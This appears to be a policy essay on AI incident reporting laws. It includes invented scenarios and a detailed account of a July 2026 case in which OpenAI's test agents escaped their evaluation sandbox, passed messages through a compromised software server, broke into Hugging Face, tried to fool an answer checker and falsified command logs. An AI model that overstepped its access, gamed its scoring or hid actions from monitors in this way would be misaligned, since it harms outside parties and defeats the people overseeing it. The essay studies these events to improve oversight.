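Critics of a broad reporting duty fear that trivial reports would overwhelm agencies. Bommasani and colleagues agree that this has happened elsewhere, so they want to begin with a tightly defined set of harms. That should work for the compulsory tier, but voluntary reports would still be numerous and uneven in quality, and an agency would have to search them by computer, as the FDA does.

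Companies also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them. Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting a developer from punishment if it reported promptly and openly and had not been wilfully negligent. They would also offer companies benefits in return for reporting, such as combined data from the whole industry. California and New York keep reports out of public records but don't promise leniency to companies that file them. Now that California has sued OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents, developers are likely to have lawyers review every sentence they submit.

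A general immunity would be hard to justify, because people injured by a product should be able to sue. The FAA's promise to pilots who report to NASA seems a better model, because it does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar promise for AI could cover near misses, which are the easiest incidents for companies to hide and leave no victims to compensate.

Reporting systems could cost governments a considerable amount. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the federal system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. The American laws on AI should cost much less because they apply to so few companies. A scheme that took voluntary reports from hundreds of millions of chatbot users would be closer in cost to the federal system.

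An agency needs more than money to gain expertise. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. Gailmard and colleagues suggest borrowing experts from universities, as drug regulators have done. Since 1998, an academic project called RADAR has investigated reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners, and has found some of them faster than the FDA did on its own.

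New York has taken the objection more seriously than California. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a dedicated office, funded by fees on developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services. In California, emergency managers can review reports and pass them on but must leave penalties to the Attorney General. Neither law provides for anything like the NRC's resident inspectors, so officials will mostly have to rely on the company's account.

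### Three events under three laws

In the first of three invented cases, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that makes a leading chatbot give dangerous help with biological weapons, but nobody has used it yet. In the second, a hundred people complain over several months that a chatbot encouraged a relative's delusions. In the third, a model working on its developer's own software turns off a monitoring program and falsifies the log to hide this. The EU column is based on the duty on general-purpose models because the high-risk rules are on hold.

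| Event | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's jailbreak | No | No | No |
| Hundred complaints | Only if a case involves serious harm that the chatbot probably helped to cause | No | No |
| Model that deceives its developer | Not unless serious harm or a serious security breach follows | Yes, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk; 15 days | Yes, on the same condition; 72 hours |

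The jailbreak is dangerous, but it does not qualify as a critical safety incident under California law because it has harmed no one and the model has not deceived its developer. The researcher could report it through the state's portal but would have to explain why it qualifies, so a voluntary channel like FLARE-AI would be more useful.

In California and New York, the hundred complaints do not qualify as a catastrophic risk even if every one involves a death, because the deaths occurred in separate conversations and the risk must concern more than 50 casualties in a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as one of the field's open problems whether to count separate harms to many people from one model as one incident or many.

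Europe's definition is broader, because it includes serious harm to one person's health. But the developer can still judge each case separately. Suppose that all hundred people went to hospital, and that the chatbot had a 20 per cent chance of having caused each breakdown. The developer could reasonably decide that a causal link was unlikely in every case and report none of them. Yet if the cases are independent:

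expected number caused by the chatbot = 100 × 0.2 = 20

chance that it caused none = 0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 5 billion

A rule that makes reporting depend on cause can therefore miss a harm that almost certainly exists. Drug regulators avoid this by collecting reports of adverse events whatever the cause, then looking for patterns.

The third case is the only one that the American laws handle better than the European law does. The California and New York laws would cover the falsified log even though nobody was hurt, and even if the developer had never released the model. The log falls below the EU's threshold, and Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that a real case of misbehaviour at OpenAI did too.

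But the developer makes the first judgement on whether the deception shows a "materially" greater catastrophic risk. It might argue that the model was only trying to finish a task and that nothing important was at stake. The exception for tests is also open to interpretation. If a model lies to its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the deception should probably count, because the developer designed the test to provoke hacking, not lying. A company that preferred not to report could still call the episode an evaluation, and the state could disagree only if it learned about the episode from someone else.

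## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: a case for accident investigation

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Neither software flaw disclosure nor drug surveillance suits this event well. Only a few OpenAI employees had used the main model involved, so no outsider could have reported its behaviour beforehand, and a single break-in can't show a pattern across cases. After a plane crash, investigators study the one event in depth. Outsiders studied this break-in in a similar way, but with far weaker powers than crash investigators have.

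### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can break into software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. Some of the exercises seem to have no solution, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

They found weaknesses in a server that supplied them with ready-made software, and used the server to leave one another messages and reach the internet. There they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and copy four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with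 the company's public models and datasets.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises. These made up 22 per cent of the set, but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Removing impossible exercises would take away much of the agents' reason to cheat, but impossible exercises are often hard to distinguish from very difficult ones.

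### Who noticed, and who was told

OpenAI's technical report is unusually frank about the warnings its staff received before the break-in.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
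| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents | The staff on call advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the software server | OpenAI rebuilt the server, told its maker, JFrog, about a flaw on 6 July, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had found intruders in its systems | It shut them out, told the police, and announced the break-in on 16 July |
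| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity on its own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. The alarm on 19 July concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack only when someone else traced it.

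Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe, and neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A body that received incident reports from both might have made the connection sooner, much as the NTSB linked two flights whose crews had made the same mistake near Dulles. But OpenAI would have had to report its July outage, which it then thought was a problem with its own server.

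### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main board and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

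They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any exercise. The agents wrongly believed that a program would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

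This corrected the first official account, in which OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models were trying to get the solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answer files better would not, by itself, remove the agents' motive.

In at least 96 of the records, or about 7 per cent, agents had falsified the logged result of a command. All the examples METR found were small experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

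OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not examine the earlier message boards, the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how it handled the incident. They also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

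The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other attacking agents. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but could not rule this out. Checking the most important findings with another company's model would have reduced this risk.

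### Compared with an air accident inquiry

The NTSB is independent of the airlines and the FAA. It decides what to investigate, can subpoena documents and witnesses, and publishes its findings. It relies on experts from the airline and the manufacturer to help collect the facts, as METR relied on OpenAI's staff, but the airline and the manufacturer cannot edit its conclusions.

| | US air accident inquiry | METR's investigation | California's lawsuit |
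|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The NTSB | METR and OpenAI by agreement, within OpenAI's dates | The Attorney General, within limits set by the court |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | No | Yes, through the court |
| Control over publication | The NTSB | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work | The court can seal evidence, and a settlement may keep it from coming out |
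| Purpose | To find the cause and prevent another accident | To understand the agents' behaviour | To establish liability and change the company's conduct |

METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. I see no reason to doubt that, but readers cannot check it. The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. An accident investigator would ask why OpenAI let the evaluation continue after 27 June, and the public has only OpenAI's brief account of that decision.

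The voluntary arrangement was quick, however. METR published its findings four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish an inquiry, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model. But the NTSB publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and an AI inquiry could do the same.

Investigators also need evidence that the accident cannot destroy. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash. In this case, OpenAI's agents had gained control of the server that held their messages before anyone copied the messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered them, but it could not be certain. Logs that agents cannot reach would serve the same purpose as a flight recorder.

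### What a lawsuit can add

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

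The warnings of May, June and July give the state's claim some support, but the public knows about them because OpenAI described them. Boone notes that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. Companies therefore have good reason to fear that their own reports will be used against them. METR also worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and it admits that this affected its wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

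American aviation law deals with this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and gather the facts themselves. A similar rule for AI would let investigators write bluntly without protecting the company from the consequences of what it did.

State prosecutors can demand documents, as Alabama did with a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but they are not specialists in AI accidents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model, but it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

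### What flaw disclosure could fix

Coordinated disclosure worked for the software flaws. OpenAI reported the ones its agents had found to JFrog, which fixed them, making everyone else who uses JFrog's software safer. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to a single JFrog release that listed eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI. Hugging Face closed the holes in its own systems.

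Repairs to the software did not change what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI blocked one route through the server on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another. Developers can change an agent's conduct by retraining it or giving it different instructions, but they cannot install a patch and then confirm that the problem is gone. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Even if this had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, seven might have been enough, since a single agent set up the main message board.

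Outsiders could have warned about the general tendency of AI agents to misbehave. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of such incidents at the major AI companies. But outsiders had no access to this particular model, so they could not have reported that it was attacking servers. California's reporting deadline would not have helped, since it starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

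### Why one event gives no statistics

The CDC could investigate RotaShield because it had 15 sick infants, a count of doses and a background rate. A single break-in provides no comparable data. If a company has one such event in a year, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run rate runs from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

A long period without any event also proves less than it seems to. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, we look for the value that would make such luck only 5 per cent likely:

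(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the chance per trial | Time needed at one evaluation a week |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 6% | 1 year |
| 520 | 0.6% | 10 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |
| 3 million | One in a million | 58,000 years |

Running thousands of agents in each evaluation would not necessarily provide three million trials quickly, because the formula requires independent trials. OpenAI's agents shared a few models and a server, and they read one another's messages. Once some had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds followed, so the 700 attackers were closer to one independent event than to 700. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a safe record for an old model may be weak evidence that a new one is safe.

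A system that learns from repeated harm therefore cannot be the main protection against a catastrophe. All 15 infants whose illnesses first alarmed CDC recovered, and CDC could stop use of the vaccine before many more fell ill. If an AI system helped to cause thousands of deaths, nobody could reasonably wait for further cases to confirm the pattern. The main protection has to work before the first catastrophe, through testing, secure containment and limits on what agents can access.

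### What near misses can add

Severe events often follow smaller ones that a reporting system could collect, as the July break-in did. On 8 May an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task could not open some linked files, so it tried to force its way through the software server later used in the break-in. By the end of June agents had used a message board, reached the internet and taken over the server. The agents that broke into Hugging Face again used a message board and reached the internet through the server, although they did not regain administrator control of it until 13 July, the last day of the attack.

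Counting near misses does not reveal how likely a catastrophe is, because:

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Suppose a laboratory records 20 escapes from its test environments in a year, none of them catastrophic. The upper bound on the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe is about 3 ÷ 20, or 15 per cent. Multiplying by 20 escapes a year gives an upper bound of three catastrophes a year. The laboratory would have calculated the same bound from a year without a catastrophe if it had never counted the escapes.

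Near misses are more useful for finding causes. If 15 of the 20 escapes have the same cause and the laboratory removes it, the risk falls by 75 per cent, provided that those 15 were as dangerous as the rest. But if each of the other five was 50 times as likely to end in catastrophe, the risk falls by only about 6 per cent. Near misses are therefore useful as warnings only of disasters that would have the same causes. An agent that cheats on a test by attacking a server may well reveal something about how people could lose control of a more capable one, but a chatbot's flattery reveals very little about whether a spy could steal its weights.

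People must also be able to detect near misses. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that system after learning what to look for, so the next incident will be a harder test. The agents also experimented with false logs. If models get better at hiding what they do, recorded near misses could fall while the danger grows.

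Finally, someone must be willing to stop the work. METR has urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones, preferably with outsiders. Records would not have been enough in June, because OpenAI's staff had already found the message board and traced it to the evaluation two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Such a rule might well have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. It will also interrupt much harmless research, and the company will have to follow it even when a deadline is close and recent alarms have been false.
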